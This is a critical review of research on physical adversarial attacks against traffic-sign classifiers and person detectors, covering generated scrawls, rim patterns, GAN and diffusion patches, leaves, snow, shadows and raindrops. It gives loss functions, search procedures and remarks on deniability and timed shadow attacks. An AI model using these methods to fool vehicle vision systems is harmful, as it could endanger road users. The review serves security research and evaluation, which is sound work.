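Scrawls made for one network also worked on others. Across seven networks trained on German signs, accuracy against these transferred scrawls ranged from 1.6% to 37.5%. Scrawls designed on VGG16 cut a simpler network's accuracy to 1.6%, but VGG16's own accuracy only to 31.3%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to VGG16's greater capacity, which they think makes it a better model to design attacks on. But scrawls from every source worked well against the simpler network, so its weakness explains the result at least as well.

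### Printed scrawls and human viewers

For a physical test, the group photographed a real "Speed Limit 20" sign 64 times, from 1, 3 and 5 metres and at angles of up to 30 degrees to either side. The classifier identified the sign correctly in 86.7% of the pictures. The group printed four scrawls based on doodles of aircraft carriers, put them on the sign and photographed it from the same range of positions. Accuracy fell to 17.2%, and the wrong classifications included "No Entry" and "Speed Limit 60".

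This is good evidence that the texture still works after being printed and photographed with a phone, but the test used only one type of sign on a university campus. The group did not print the original doodles for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the texture and how much from hiding part of the sign. The distances were also short. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 5 metres in just over a third of a second, so its software has to read the sign from much further away, where a small scrawl fills only a few pixels.

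Liu and colleagues did not ask anyone whether the scrawls looked natural. Two of them later co-authored *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). It found 20 papers that called their physical attacks natural or stealthy, 11 of which had run no experiment to support the claim.

Viewers spotted most of PS-GAN's patches in a test by a competing group. Luo, Bai and Zhao (2020), in *Generating Adversarial yet Inconspicuous Patches with a Single Image*, asked people to mark pictures that contained a synthetic patch. People marked 89.90% of the pictures with PS-GAN patches, 93.63% of those with Brown's patches and 12.15% of the untouched ones. They marked only 36.96% of the pictures with the group's own patches, which blend into the background. The result counts against the realism of PS-GAN's images in general,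 but the test used ImageNet pictures and the viewers were searching for patches. It is weaker evidence about a scrawl on a street sign, which drivers have no reason to examine. *Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch* (2023) also describes PS-GAN's patches as "still not as realistic as real scrawls".

The blended patches were less effective in print. *Inconspicuous Adversarial Patches for Fooling Image Recognition Systems on Mobile Devices* (2021), a longer account of the method, reports that they reduced accuracy on five real signs from 89.3% to 45.3%. The drop was smaller than PS-GAN's, although the classifiers were different.

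### A pattern on the rim

Grad-CAM often highlights the digits or the arrow on a road sign. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue against altering these areas because drivers look there too and would quickly notice a change. Their method, TSEP-Attack, puts the pattern on the sign's rim instead.

The attack first traces the sign with a segmentation program, Segment Anything. It keeps only the outermost contour and turns it into a ring whose width is 4% of the picture's shorter side. On average, the ring covers a little under 10% of the picture, several times the area of a PS-GAN scrawl.

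The generator starts from a texture averaged from samples of the sign's own rim, then learns corrections to it. Ji and colleagues argue that a GAN struggles to balance disguise and attack when the patch's place and shape are fixed, so they dropped the discriminator and wrote the disguise directly into the objective:

$$L = L_{adv} + \lambda_1 L_{color} + g(\Delta E)\,\lambda_2 L_{texture}$$

Here the attack loss is the target model's score for the correct label, averaged over four random changes of rotation, size, brightness and contrast, following Athalye and colleagues. The colour loss penalises extreme colours and colours far from the surroundings. The texture loss compares the ring's pattern with the background and penalises roughness.

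ΔE is the difference between the average colour of the ring and that of the background, on a scale designed so that equal steps look equally large to people. The factor *g* switches the texture loss on only once the colours are close:

$$g(\Delta E) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-4(12-\Delta E)}}$$

It is almost 0 at a difference of 14, exactly 0.5 at 12 and almost 1 at 10, so the program matches the colours first and then refines the texture.

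The threshold of 12 is generous, since differences between 10 and 49 are clearly noticeable on the scale the paper cites. Comparing averages is also a weak test, because red and green blotches could average out to the same grey as the background, and only the other terms would discourage them.

The group tested the attack on 265 pictures, covering 53 kinds of sign, that all four target models had classified correctly. The highest white-box success rates were 80.08% for ResNet50, 84.09% for GTSRB-CNN, 89.23% for ResNet18 and 91.95% for MobileNetV3. The transfer test used only patterns that had already fooled one network, and up to 74.0% of them fooled another. Patterns made on the other three networks were much less successful against GTSRB-CNN.

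For the physical test, Ji and colleagues printed whole altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 to 1.5 metres. Patterns made for GTSRB-CNN fooled it in 78.3% of the photographs and the other three networks in 43.3% to 51.7%. The success rate fell as the distance increased. If the printed sign filled the 21 cm width of the sheet, a photograph from 1.5 metres would be like one of a real 60 cm wide sign from about 4.3 metres.

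Printing the whole sign also avoided having to fit a thin ring onto a real sign. The program builds the ring by extending the sign's outline both inwards and outwards, so part of the pattern may lie beyond the edge of the metal.

The group left human tests of naturalness to future work and relied on measures of image similarity. On the structural similarity index, where identical pictures score 1, the ring scored 0.929 and Brown's garish patch 0.959. Brown's patch probably scored higher because it leaves more of the picture unchanged. Since the index ranks the garish patch above the ring, it is a poor guide to what a driver would notice.

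The rim attack also lacks a control like the ordinary scrawl. Ji and colleagues compared rings of three widths and found that wider ones worked better, but they did not test a plain ring, so some of the attack's success may come simply from covering or recolouring the border.

### Model attention and driver attention

Fairly good evidence indicates that classifiers rely on the middle of a sign. Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß (2021), in *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*, trained 108 classifiers on synthetic signs and mapped which parts of the images contributed most to their classifications. The classifiers relied strongly on the pictograms and only sometimes on the border. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, found that Grad-CAM maps of strong networks highlighted digits, shapes and the outlines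 of symbols. Maps of lightweight networks often highlighted incomplete or peripheral regions, so a rim attack might work better against those networks.

TSEP-Attack shows that an attack can also work from outside the most important region. It needed a larger area, which fits the finding of Liu and colleagues that less sensitive positions require more distortion. No one has tested the two attacks on the same networks and signs, so it is unknown how much an attacker loses by moving the patch to the rim.

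There is less evidence about drivers. Ji and colleagues assert that drivers look at the digits and arrows, but did not track anyone's eyes. In a survey of 121 people for *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), 68% took an altered picture containing the word "STOP" for a stop sign, which suggests that people rely largely on the text. Li and colleagues tracked the eyes of 126 participants, but showed them simulated cars with adversarial paintwork rather than signs. Participants rated the paintwork as less natural when their gaze stayed more on the car.

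Researchers also disagree about whether to alter the rim. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (*Natural AE*, 2020) avoided the letters and white edge of a stop sign because they considered changes to white areas "the easiest to be perceived". They altered mainly the red background in between, and their printed signs fooled detectors in 60% to 82% of outdoor photographs. Neither group tested its choice on people. The better choice may depend on the sign, since a blotch could stand out more on a white edge than on a red border.

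Overlap between the two regions is a greater problem for TSEP-Attack than for PS-GAN, because TSEP-Attack depends on drivers not noticing the ring. PS-GAN can still work if drivers notice the scrawl, as long as they dismiss it as vandalism. But a scrawl across the digits is also more likely to make somebody clean or replace the sign.

The overlap is also incomplete. Austria has a sign warning of wrong-way drivers that shows three cars and an arrow. Maletzky and colleagues' classifiers relied on the two cars at the bottom, barely used the arrow, and did not use the car at the top. A patch over the bottom two cars might defeat the classifier while leaving the arrow visible to drivers. An attacker would need both a Grad-CAM map and a map of where drivers look to find such gaps systematically. Neither PS-GAN nor TSEP-Attack uses the latter.

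## Patches found by searching a pretrained image generator

The moth attack and PS-GAN both train a generator as part of the attack. An attacker can instead take a pretrained generator, leave it unchanged, and search its latent space for a picture that fools the target model. Song and colleagues had earlier found whole images of digits this way. Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, applied the idea to patches and found pictures of dogs that stop a detector from detecting the person wearing them.

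Most later work of this kind also hides people from detectors, usually with a print on clothing, and does not involve road signs. Hu and colleagues present their patch partly as protection against surveillance. The results still matter for signs because they show how much weaker an attack becomes when its patch has to look like an ordinary picture.

### Searching for a dog

Hu and colleagues used BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet. It takes a label and a list *z* of 120 random numbers. They fixed the label at "dog", drew a random *z*, and adjusted it step by step to solve

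$$\min_{z}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_j\, O_j\,C_j\Big] + 0.1\,L_{tv}(G(z)) \qquad \text{with } |z_i|\le\tau \text{ for every } i$$

The program pastes the picture *G(z)* onto the clothes of the people in photograph *x* and runs the detector. For each box *j* the detector returns, *O* is its confidence that the box contains any object, and *C* is the probability that the object is a person. If one box has values of 0.9 and 0.8 and another has 0.6 and 0.9, the products of *O* and *C* are 0.72 and 0.54, so the search lowers the first box's product until it drops below 0.54, then works on the second box. The last term, total variation, penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. Gradients pass back through the detector and generator to *z*, so this is a white-box attack.

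The limit τ is needed because a generator makes realistic pictures only from the kind of input it received in training. BigGAN's training inputs came from a bell curve centred on zero. The discriminator never checked pictures made from inputs far from zero, so the search could find a *z* there that produces a garish pattern. After each step, the program resets any number in *z* above τ to τ and any number below −τ to −τ. The paper's introduction describes this as limiting how far the search travels from its starting point, but the formula limits the distance from zero.

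The group set τ to 50, a very loose limit. More than 99.9% of the numbers drawn from the bell curve lie between −4 and 4, so the search could go far beyond the values the generator was trained on. The fixed label and the smoothness penalty may therefore have helped keep the dogs recognizable.

### What the dogs did to detectors

The tests used 288 photographs of people and measured mean average precision (mAP), which combines how many of the people a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. The group treated each detector's output on the unpatched photographs as correct, so each detector scores 100% without a patch, and a lower score means a stronger attack.

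On YOLOv4-tiny, a small, fast detector, the dog patch reduced the score to 8.67%. A plain white square reduced it to 59.66% and a grey one to 64.74%, so covering part of the person accounts for some of the drop, but the pattern accounts for more. An unconstrained patch that Thys and colleagues published in 2019 reduced the score to 3.25%, although they designed it on a different detector, YOLOv2. On each of the six detectors tested, it lowered the score more than any of Hu's patches did.

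The dog patches worked better on some detectors they weren't made for than on others. The one made for YOLOv4-tiny lowered another small detector's score to 21.69%, but Faster R-CNN, which has a different design, still scored 59.97%, barely below its 61.54% with the grey square. Shrinking the patch from 0.2 to 0.1 on the group's scale, which is relative to the size of the person, also weakened the attack, raising the score from 17.27% to 74.60%.

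For a physical test, the group printed the dog on a T-shirt at 40 by 30 cm and filmed the wearer from about two metres away. YOLOv4-tiny detected the wearer in 24% to 38% of cases indoors and 43% to 44% outdoors. It always detected a companion in an ordinary shirt.

Hu and colleagues argue that making a patch look natural necessarily weakens it. Detectors learn from huge collections of photographs to ignore ordinary variation, so a more ordinary-looking patch has less to exploit. To test this, they made five patches whose latent numbers reached different sizes and asked ten people to rank them by how natural they looked. The patches worked better the less natural they looked.

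### One flower for any picture

In *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems*, Doan, Xue and colleagues (2021) attacked classifiers. They trained a GAN on 945 flower photographs from Google Images, froze it, and looked for a single flower patch that would make a classifier give any picture a chosen label. Yakura's method instead makes each moth for one particular photograph.

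The search starts from a random flower and changes each of its latent numbers by 0.01 per step, for 20 steps. Each number can therefore move at most 0.2 from its starting value, a much tighter limit than Hu's τ. If no flower along the way fools the target model on enough of the sample pictures, the program starts again from another random flower. The search thus consists largely of trying many flowers and improving each one slightly.

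Four flowers, each found using 100 sample pictures, forced their target labels, such as "pineapple", on 94% to 95% of the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set. One flower's success rate stayed between 91.8% and 96.5% across nine positions in the picture. Ordinary flowers did little harm. In a control test on 1,000 pictures, pasting random flowers over about 20% of each picture raised the classifier's error rate, counting any wrong label, from 21.1% to 30.5%.

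Disguising the patches as flowers increased the size they needed more than it reduced their effectiveness. Flowers that covered more than 10% of the picture were about as effective as Brown's unconstrained patch at the same size. When Doan and colleagues dropped the disguise and let the attack retrain the generator, patches covering about 5% succeeded nearly every time.

Doan and colleagues also tested their flower patches on German traffic signs, which is rare in this line of work. The patches caused misreadings in up to 95.75% of pictures, compared with 18.71% for random flowers, 20.73% for coloured squares and 3.23% for clean signs. The tests were digital and used pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. The group says its patches cover 10% to 20% of the picture. On a 75 cm sign that filled the frame, such a patch would be 24 to 34 cm wide.

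### Searching without gradients

Both of these searches need access to the target model's internals, but the method in *Patch of Invisibility* (Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper, 2023) needs only the model's output. It closely resembles PEPG, but searches for the picture instead of the position. Each round, it adds random offsets to *z*, makes a patch from each result, and uses the detector's scores to decide which way to move *z*. This is feasible because *z* has only 120 numbers, whereas a patch of 256 by 256 pixels has almost 200,000 values and would take far more attempts to search by trial and error. The search still drifted towards abstract pictures, so Lapid and colleagues set τ to 10 and added a second classifier to favour patches that resemble the chosen kind of object.

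With a budget of 110,000 queries, the best patches lowered average precision for people as follows. The two comparison patches had white-box access.

| Detector | No patch | Black-box patch | Hu's method | Unconstrained patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-YOLOv3 | 100.0% | 23.2% | 16.9% | 8.4% |
| Tiny-YOLOv4 | 93.0% | 16.3% | 14.5% | 11.3% |
| YOLOv5s | 94.0% | 28.6% | 36.1% | 25.6% |
| SSD-L | 72.4% | 37.2% | 35.9% | 43.7% |
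| L-DETR | 95.4% | 57.3% | 86.6% | 85.9% |

Searching without the detector's gradient weakened the patches surprisingly little. They beat both white-box attacks on L-DETR but only one of the two on YOLOv5s and one on SSD-L, although the paper describes them as better than both on those two detectors. The black-box results are also the best of eight settings for each detector, while the white-box attacks ran with their default settings.

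All of the tests were digital. The method also needs the detector's confidence scores, which some online services return, but someone outside a car would normally learn at most which sign its dashboard displays.

### Diffusion models in place of GANs

*Diffusion to Confusion* (Lin, Chu and colleagues, 2023) replaced the GAN with Stable Diffusion, a widely used model that makes pictures from text. The attack starts with a picture generated from a phrase such as "dog". In each round, the program adds noise to the picture until it is halfway to static, removes the noise in three steps guided by the same phrase, and pastes the result onto people in photographs. It then adjusts the picture using the detector's gradient.

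The noise and the phrase serve the same purpose as τ in Hu's method. Noise removes fine detail, including detail that looks odd, and the model replaces it with detail that fits the phrase. Too little noise produced patches much like those from earlier methods, while too much made the gradient vanish and stalled the search. When the group removed the phrase during the attack, the patch lost its natural look but was barely stronger (8.21% against 8.45% on YOLOv4-tiny).

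Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model*, trained a diffusion model on about 5,000 cat photographs and searched its starting noise. In place of a hard limit, they penalised noise whose mean μ and spread σ depart from those of the training noise. The standard penalty of this kind is ½(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1), which is zero when μ is 0 and σ is 1. (The paper prints μ without the square, which would reward ever more negative means.)

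The next table shows mAP on the same test photographs. Each disguised patch was made for the detector in its column, but the unconstrained patch is the YOLOv2 patch in every column.

| Patch | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 2.13% | 22.51% | 3.25% |
| GAN dog, Hu and colleagues | 12.06% | 34.93% | 8.67% |
| Diffusion picture, Lin and colleagues | 11.62% | 28.53% | 8.45% |
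| Diffusion cat, Chen and colleagues | 11.73% | 31.96% | 15.48% |
| Diffusion picture before the attack | 62.74% | 71.15% | 63.84% |
| Grey square | 72.66% | 74.17% | 64.74% |

Lin's newer generator mainly improved how the patches looked. Lin's patches were slightly to moderately stronger than Hu's against the detector they were made for, but not against other detectors. Averaged over nine of those, Lin's YOLOv4-tiny patch scored 38.35%, Hu's 36.99% and the unconstrained patch 19.86% (lower means a stronger attack).

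When a person held one of Chen's cat patches, the detector stopped reporting the person but correctly reported a cat. Chen and colleagues say that Hu's dog patches were not detected as dogs. A system that checks its own output for oddities might notice a cat that appears to float at chest height.

A defence can change which patch works best. Lin and colleagues tried a program that finds patches and masks them before YOLOv2 processes the picture. YOLOv2's score rose from 2.68% to 24.53% under the unconstrained patch and from 12.06% to 16.32% under Hu's, but stayed at 11.62% under their own. They suspect that the program missed their patch because it had been trained only on noisy ones. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, reached a similar conclusion from 11 defences and 13 attacks, and found that training on more varied patches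 helps.

Later diffusion attacks refine this method. *BadPatch* (2024) also found that starting halfway through the noising process works well, and that further rounds of optimisation make a patch stronger but less natural-looking. *AdvLogo* (2024) reports better average transfer than Hu's method, but relied on a program's aesthetic score to compare how the patches look. All the diffusion patches listed under physical attacks in the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) target general object detectors. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) applies the same kind of search to face-recognition systems.

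### What viewers called natural

Hu and colleagues ran two surveys of 24 people each, one mixing their patches with other groups' patches and one mixing them with real images. Participants voted for the pictures that looked natural to them. Doan and colleagues used the same procedure with 250 people per survey. The other studies varied the procedure, so the scores below are comparable only within a row.

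| Survey | Viewers | Unconstrained patch | Disguised patch | Real photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 24 per survey | 8.3% | 62.5% to 75% | 100% |
| Doan and colleagues | 250 per survey | 12.0% | about 90% | 97.2% |
| Lapid and colleagues | 40 | 14.6% | 72.3% | none shown |
| Lin and colleagues | 114 | 2.63% | 69.29% | 99.99% |

Chen's cats scored 87.3 out of 100 with 30 viewers, well above the rival patches they saw.

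Every group found a wide gap in naturalness between its own patches and unconstrained ones. That finding is convincing, but the finer rankings of methods are not. Hu's patches scored 59.6% in Lapid's survey, 14.03% in Lin's and at least 62.5% in Hu's own. Lin's group first showed participants examples of what it meant by a natural patch, which may have made them stricter. In Lapid's survey, the scores of Hu's three patches ranged from 25% to 100%, so the choice of patches could easily decide which method ranks first.

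Viewers in these surveys were also asked about the picture by itself, and none were shown a patch on a road sign. A dog may look natural as a picture or on a T-shirt, but on a stop sign it would at best pass for a sticker. Doan and colleagues acknowledge that flowers do not look in place everywhere.

### Is it better to leave the generator alone?

Pavlitskaya, Codău and Zöllner (2022), in *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection*, compared searching a pretrained generator with Yakura and colleagues' approach of training one during the attack. Pavlitskaya's group had a harder task than Hu's because a single patch at a fixed place in the picture had to suppress detections of everything around it, including people and cars it did not cover.

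Judged by mAP over all kinds of object, every method looks excellent. The score fell from 43.8% to between 3.8% and 4.4% with the disguised patches, and to 3.4% with an unconstrained one. But a plain black square brought it down to 4.2%, so this measure reveals almost nothing about the patterns. The scores for people are more informative:

| Patch | Average precision for people |
|---|---|
| None | 80.3% |
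| Black square | 55.2% |
| Generator trained during the attack | 46.0% |
| Same type of generator, pretrained | 41.2% |
| BigGAN, pretrained | 32.0% to 41.8% |
| Unconstrained | 28.4% |

The pretrained generators did better, and BigGAN made the most realistic pictures. The group did not train BigGAN during the attack because of the computation required, so the fair comparison is between the two versions of the smaller generator (46.0% and 41.2%). That difference is modest with only 45 test pictures. No viewers judged the results, and the smaller pretrained generator's daisy was no longer recognizable as a flower.

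A frozen generator does not guarantee a natural picture either. In one run, BigGAN's daisy turned completely black and still hid a person from the detector. Randomly varying the brightness, contrast and noise during the search prevented this but made the patch somewhat weaker.

### Creases, rotation and blur

*DAP* (2023) argues that GAN-generated patches work poorly under real-world distortions. The reasoning is that a generator with few inputs can produce only a limited range of images, and few of those will fool a detector and keep doing so under creases, rotation and changes of light. In the paper's tests, simulated creases cut the success rate of Hu's patch against YOLOv3-tiny from 89.98% to 30.8%. When printed, Hu's patch succeeded 30% of the time flat and 20% crumpled, compared with 75% and 65% for the DAP patch, which was made by adjusting pixels directly while keeping them close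 to a chosen photograph.

This comparison favours the newer patch, because only that patch was trained with creases. A fairer test in the same paper retrained the GAN method with the distortions included. The score on YOLOv3 rose from 47.57% to 52.07%, which means the attack weakened only slightly, but it was already weaker than the one Hu and colleagues had reported on that detector, where the score was 34.93%. The two groups' simulated creases also differ greatly in severity, since in Hu's own test they raised the score on YOLOv4-tiny only from 8.67% to 12.77%.

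Hu and colleagues' own results give the objection better support. When they combined all their distortions, including blur and partial covering, the score rose to 63.37%, and training with those distortions brought it down only to 60.44%. At that score, the dog patch is only slightly more effective than a grey square is on undistorted pictures. They too suspected that the latent space was too small. However, their T-shirt must have creased as its wearer moved, and it still hid the wearer most of the time indoors.

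Creases hardly matter on a rigid road sign, but distance does. Zheng and colleagues printed 30 kinds of patch and photographed them from up to nine metres away. Average precision rose from 60% to 85% as the distance increased, so the attacks weakened within a few metres.

### A generator that knows what signs look like

In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied the latent search to road signs and disguised the attack as ordinary wear. They trained a GAN on pictures of clean and damaged signs. It takes a picture of a clean sign and a "damage code", a list of numbers that determines the rust, cracks, fading and dirt, and produces a worn version of the sign. The attack then keeps the generator fixed and adjusts the code until a classifier's confidence in the correct label drops.

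The generator receives the whole sign, so the damage can follow the sign's shape and colours. The generators that produced Hu's dog and Doan's flower receive no information about the surface where the patch will be placed. The search must also preserve the sign's meaning, so the training includes a term for that.

Although Irshad and colleagues describe the damage as emerging over time, as ordinary wear does, an attacker would have to add the computed pattern by printing a new face for the sign or painting the rust on. That would take more work than applying a sticker, but the pattern would be harder to remove, and a road crew might mistake it for ordinary wear. The attack fooled classifiers on two sign datasets, in digital and physical tests. Adding the generated signs to a classifier's training data also improved its accuracy on signs with real damage, which suggests that the generated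 wear resembles real wear in ways that affect classification.

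## Fallen leaves and snow on road signs

An attacker can also skip the generator and choose only where on the sign to put an ordinary object. Wei, Guo and Yu (2021) did this with everyday stickers in *Adversarial Sticker*. Their evolutionary search tried batches of positions and angles, kept the best and varied them. On 1,000 pictures of Chinese road signs, the stickers fooled a YOLO detector 83.5% of the time, after an average of 435 queries. They also put stickers on two real signs and photographed them from one and three metres, and the detector read a speed limit of 100 as 40 or 30.

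The sticker's colours are not part of the attack, so it doesn't matter much if a camera distorts them. *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (Etim and Szefer, 2024) uses the same approach but replaces the sticker with an autumn leaf, which need not look as if someone put it there.

### A grid search with three leaves

The target model was LISA-CNN, the small classifier of US signs that Eykholt and colleagues had attacked with stickers. It has three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and it recognises 16 kinds of sign. Etim and Szefer used one picture each of five signs, and pictures of a maple, an oak and a poplar leaf. For each of the 15 pairs, a program searched as follows:

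1. It scales the leaf so that the square around it has between 10% and 50% of the sign's area.
2. It turns the leaf to one of eight angles, 45 degrees apart.
3. It pastes the leaf at each point of a grid where it fits entirely within the sign, and runs the classifier each time.
4. Of all the placements that cause an error, it keeps the one with the highest confidence in the wrong label.

The table shows the label and confidence for each pair.

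| Sign | Maple | Oak | Poplar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | Yield (70%) | Yield (76%) | Yield (87%) |
| Stop | Pedestrian crossing (59%) | Stop (65%) | Stop (88%) |
| Turn right | Pedestrian crossing (63%) | Signal ahead (42%) | Added lane (38%) |
| Pedestrian crossing | Signal ahead (78%) | Signal ahead (80%) | Signal ahead (82%) |
| Merge | Pedestrian crossing (97%) | Pedestrian crossing (97%) | Pedestrian crossing (97%) |

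The attack succeeded in 10 of the 15 pairs. One of the three leaves made the classifier misread the stop sign, and none made it misread the yield sign. One likely reason is that merge and pedestrian crossing signs in the US are yellow diamonds that differ mainly in their symbol, so a leaf over the symbol hides most of what distinguishes them. Stop and yield signs have distinctive shapes, which stay visible because the leaf must fit inside the sign.

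This is weak evidence of a threat on the road. The test used only five photographs, one for each kind of sign. The leaves were added digitally, so they didn't curl, cast shadows or change appearance as a car approached. The paper doesn't give the sizes of the leaves that worked, which matters because the possible sizes vary so much. On a stop sign 75 cm across, the square around the leaf would range from 22 cm wide, about right for a very large maple leaf, to 48 cm.

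The paper calls the attack black-box, but like the patch search of Lapid and colleagues, the attack needs the model's output for every trial. An attacker targeting a passing car would have to rely on transfer from a surrogate model, which the paper does not test.

Etim and Szefer also looked for signs of the attack by comparing the edges in each altered picture with those in the clean one. The average brightness of the edges changed by 7.5% in successful attacks and 3.7% in failed ones. However, the two groups overlap, and all the failures come from two road signs, so the difference may be due to the road signs rather than the attacks. A car would also usually have no clean picture of the road sign for comparison.

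### Nine snowballs

In a follow-up, *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2025), Etim and Szefer attacked the same classifier with pictures of snow. They used five new Google Street View photographs of the same kinds of sign, all of which the classifier had classified correctly before the snow was added. Three commercial image generators each produced three snowball pictures. Unlike the moths, these pictures were generated without using the target model, so the attack again depended entirely on where they were placed.

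The classifier misread 43 of the 45 combinations, and both exceptions were yield signs. All nine snowballs worked on the stop sign, which the classifier took for "speed limit 25" five times, "yield" twice, and "speed limit 45" and "signal ahead" once each. The snowballs may have been more effective because they were larger, but the paper doesn't give their size. Parts of the paper describe the attack as snow building up step by step, but the tables report nine pictures, each pasted on separately.

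The merge sign is the most informative case. The classifier labeled the clean Street View picture "merge" with 77% confidence. With any of the nine snowballs, it chose "pedestrian crossing" with at least 96% confidence, much as it had with the three leaves on a different photograph. Because all twelve objects produced the same error at nearly the same confidence, the choice of object probably matters little. The classifier seems to label a merge sign "pedestrian crossing" whenever something covers the right part of it.

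A full search took about 95 minutes for each snowball on the stop sign and 12 to 13 minutes on the merge sign. To save time, the program found the best spot for one snowball and then searched only the surrounding quarter of the sign for the other eight. This cut the time on the stop sign by about 86%, a little more than the reduction in area would suggest. The paper gives no success rates for the smaller search, so it is unclear whether the area around one snowball's best spot also works for the others.

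### Shadows and raindrops

A shadow attack leaves no physical trace on the sign for a road crew to find. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, simulated triangular shadows by reducing the lightness of the covered pixels to 43%, the average they measured in photographs of real shadows. A search then moved the triangle's three corners until the classifier made a mistake. The attack succeeded on 98.23% of US signs and 90.47% of German ones, typically after about a hundred queries.

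Outdoors, the group used a piece of cardboard to cast the shadow on a "speed limit 25" sign and filmed it while moving closer. The classifier misclassified the sign in all 220 frames, labeling it "speed limit 35" in 96% of them. As in the sticker tests of Eykholt and colleagues, someone had marked the sign in each frame by hand.

If the cardboard stays in place, its shadow moves with the sun, so the attack can run on a schedule. In a simulation, the classifier classified a German "speed limit 30" sign correctly until shortly after 8:28 in the morning, then as 80 for two minutes, then as 20 for 45 seconds, and then correctly again. Anyone who inspected the sign at noon would find nothing wrong with it, though the cardboard would still be hanging nearby.

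Raindrop attacks alter the camera's view instead of the sign. In *AdvRain* (Guesmi, Hanif and Shafique, 2023), the attacker searches for the drop positions that do the most harm, prints the drops on a transparent film, and sticks it over the lens. *Adversarial Attack with Raindrops* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) trains a GAN to add realistic drops to a picture and searches its latent space for drops that cause errors. An attacker who can reach the lens has easier ways to disable a camera, so these attacks are less practical than putting a leaf on a sign. The papers are useful mainly because both also test drops in random positions.

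### Deniability

Etim and Szefer's main argument for using leaves is plausible deniability. Anyone who finds a sticker or fresh paint on a sign knows that a person put it there, but a leaf may have come from the nearest tree. The moth and the scrawl mainly have to avoid making drivers suspicious, while a leaf might also seem innocent to someone investigating a crash. A scrawl may pass for ordinary vandalism, but it still shows that a person marked the sign.

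The argument suits a real leaf better than the leaves in the experiment. The search selects one picture at one size and angle. An attacker would have to find a leaf that matches it or print one, and a printed leaf is as clearly man-made as a sticker. A dry leaf will not stay on upright metal for long, and glue behind it would reveal the attack. The leaf would also look natural only in the right season and near a suitable tree, and it would raise suspicion if leaves kept appearing in the same place on several signs. As the snowball paper acknowledges, wind and melting can end a snow attack early, although they also remove the evidence.

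Deniability depends as well on how often stray leaves cause errors. Suppose that a share *q* of the leaves found on signs are there because of an attack, that a leaf placed on purpose causes an error with probability *s*, and that a stray leaf does so with probability *r*. If a leaf has caused an error, the odds that it was an attack are

$$\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid\text{error})}{P(\text{accident}\mid\text{error})}=\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{s}{r}$$

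This example sets *s* to two thirds, the success rate in the leaf tests, and assumes that one leaf in 10,000 is part of an attack. If one stray leaf in 100 causes an error, the odds are about 150 to 1 that a leaf which causes an error landed there by accident, and the attacker is safe from suspicion. If only one stray leaf in 100,000 does, the odds are nearly 7 to 1 in favour of an attack, and the leaf's position is itself evidence. The attack is therefore easiest to deny when the classifier is one that stray leaves would often fool anyway, which is also when an attacker needs it least.

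### Attack or accident

A leaf that makes a classifier misread a sign is an attack if a person put it there and an ordinary recognition failure if the wind did. The snowball paper makes this distinction less clear because its attacker can simply rely on snow that gathers naturally. The outcome is the same for the people in the car, but the remedy may differ. Frequent natural failures require a more reliable classifier, while errors that only a search can find require a defence against someone who searches for them.

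The two cases differ in *r*, the success rate of random placement, which the leaf paper does not report. Its grid search must have produced the data needed to calculate *r*, because the program ran the classifier at every position, but the paper gives only the best placement for each pair. If a search tried 1,000 independent placements and each had a 0.1% chance of causing an error, it would find at least one error 63% of the time, close to the leaves' success rate of 10 in 15. Neighbouring placements are not really independent, but the example shows that a search can succeed often even if stray leaves very rarely cause errors. It is also possible that stray leaves often cause errors, and the results for the merge sign make that easy to believe.

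Other experiments mostly find that position matters a great deal. Guesmi and colleagues compared three arrangements of raindrops on photographs of everyday objects. Accuracy was 97% with randomly placed drops, 76% with another unoptimised arrangement and 40% with the best arrangement their search found. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026), an attack with an infrared display in front of a stop sign worked far less reliably when the display partly covered the letter S than when it was in the position chosen using a heat map. Two unoptimised arrangements and one alternative position are too few to estimate *r*, but they count against the idea that any obstruction is enough to fool a model. So does the control test in the PS-GAN paper, in which unaltered doodles did little harm, although they were much smaller than the leaves.

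The test with real raindrops suggests the opposite. Liu and colleagues sprayed water at random on a pane of glass, moved the pane about in front of a camera and filmed each picture of a sign for five seconds. The classifier misread at least one frame for 54% of the Chinese signs and 59% of the German ones. These figures are much less alarming than they sound, because a single misread frame was enough to count. At 25 frames a second, an error rate of only 0.6% per frame would produce the Chinese figure if the frames were independent, and a system that combines many frames could outvote such errors. Errors caused by a leaf on the sign are harder to outvote because the leaf covers the same spot in every frame.

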